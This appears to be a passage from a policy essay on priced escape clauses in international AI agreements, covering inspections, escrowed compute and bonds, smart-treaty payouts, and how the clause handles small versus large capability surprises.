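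Extra inspections would also make the escape less dangerous. Inspectors on site could confirm that a country was exceeding its limit by only the agreed amount, and could raise the alarm if it went further. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a similar way to repair an agreement after a violation. The offender could temporarily offer more transparency and accept more intrusive inspections, though this works only if the violation has not given it too large an advantage. Extra inspections would be most burdensome for a country with military secrets near its data centres, and such a country might prefer to cheat.

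Sharing safety results is more useful as a regular duty than as a condition for using the escape clause. In one of Gan's scenarios, both countries eventually finish developing very advanced AI, and the leader pauses alone for as long as it safely can. The probability of catastrophe falls from 94% to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. A country that benefits this much from its rival's safety gives up little by sharing its results, so having to share them would hardly deter it from using the clause.

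Compute is probably the best form of payment in kind. Inspectors can count registered chips, and a breakthrough that lets each chip do more also makes giving one up a greater loss. Payment in chips would also help as compute grows during a pause. In Gan's example, a year's suspension allows at least twice as much progress in the second year as in the first, so a fixed sum of money would deter fewer and fewer escapes, while a fixed share of a country's chips would lose less of its deterrent effect.

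But a price that grows with the surprise can become too high to work. Suppose a country must surrender a quarter of its chips to escape, and losing them cancels a quarter of what it gains by escaping. After a surprise worth 8, the price is 2, which a country with a discount factor of 0.4 will accept. After a surprise worth 80, the price is 20, which is above the ceiling of 4.2, so the country would keep its chips and abandon the agreement. The price should therefore rise with the ordinary temptation to escape but stop rising before it reaches the ceiling, which the parties can only estimate.

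A posted bond can get around the ceiling on the escape price, which exists because a country that cheats avoids paying that price. If someone else already holds the payment, and the country forfeits it whether it escapes lawfully or cheats, cheating saves nothing. Suppose q is 0.9, so that no ordinary price would work. A country that has deposited 1.1 still has a reason to use the clause properly, since it would lose the same 1.1 by cheating and might also lose the agreement.

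An escrow deposit only helps if the holder can keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could make a promise of restraint credible, describes compute as a promising deposit because a country could leave it in escrow indefinitely and still use it for legitimate purposes. But the paper also raises serious doubts, because the deposits that are politically feasible may be small compared with the gains from powerful AI, and a country with powerful AI might be able to steal its deposit back. The holder might be able to destroy the deposited chips first, but only if they were kept within its reach.

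*Smart treaties* (2025) proposes a bond that a computer program would hold and pay out automatically. The program can transfer only money it holds, so countries must deposit the whole penalty in advance. If they deposit a cryptocurrency and its value falls, the penalty may no longer outweigh the gain from striking first, so to be safe they would have to deposit more than they would in ordinary money. Automatic payment also leaves open the difficult question of who tells the program that a country has cheated.

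### Small surprises and large ones

The clause works best when the surprise is modest and easy to reverse. Suppose a developer finds a cheap way to make an existing model much better at programming, and the developer's government comes under pressure to let more customers use the model than the agreement allows. Rivals could probably copy the improvement within months, inspectors could see how many chips were serving customers, and the government could restore the old limit afterwards.

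If there is only a 10% chance that this frees the country from later retaliation, any price between 1 and about 3.9 works in the tariff example. Countries with a discount factor of 0.4 keep an agreement that they would lose without the clause, and nobody has to decide whether the improvement counts as a jump in capability. For limits of this kind, a priced escape clause may well be better than any of the more elaborate ways to get countries to tell the truth or to check whether they have.

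A large surprise is different because the danger grows along with the temptation. When a steel industry gains political influence, its government wants a tariff more, but this does not make the tariff more harmful to foreign producers. A breakthrough that makes another training run more valuable may also make that run much more likely to cause a catastrophe. If an escape after a large surprise harmed the partner by 30 instead of 10, each country's average in the example would fall from about 9.4 to 5.4. That is still better than no agreement, under which the partner would suffer the same harm, but it is a poor result for an agreement meant to prevent that harm.

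Some commitments also require a country to do more after a surprise, for example to halt training that was previously allowed. An escape clause would let the country pay to keep training. The countries most willing to pay would be those with the most promising new models, which are the models their partners most want to stop.

Drafters could therefore offer an escape clause for limits on use but not for limits on training. They would still have to decide what happens when a country wants to leave the agreement altogether. Scher and colleagues' draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must help to certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. This requirement is meant to make leaving harmless rather than to put a price on it. A country leaving because of a breakthrough would have little reason to cooperate, and the coalition would then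 have to rely on sanctions or, as a last resort, use force to disrupt the country's AI development.
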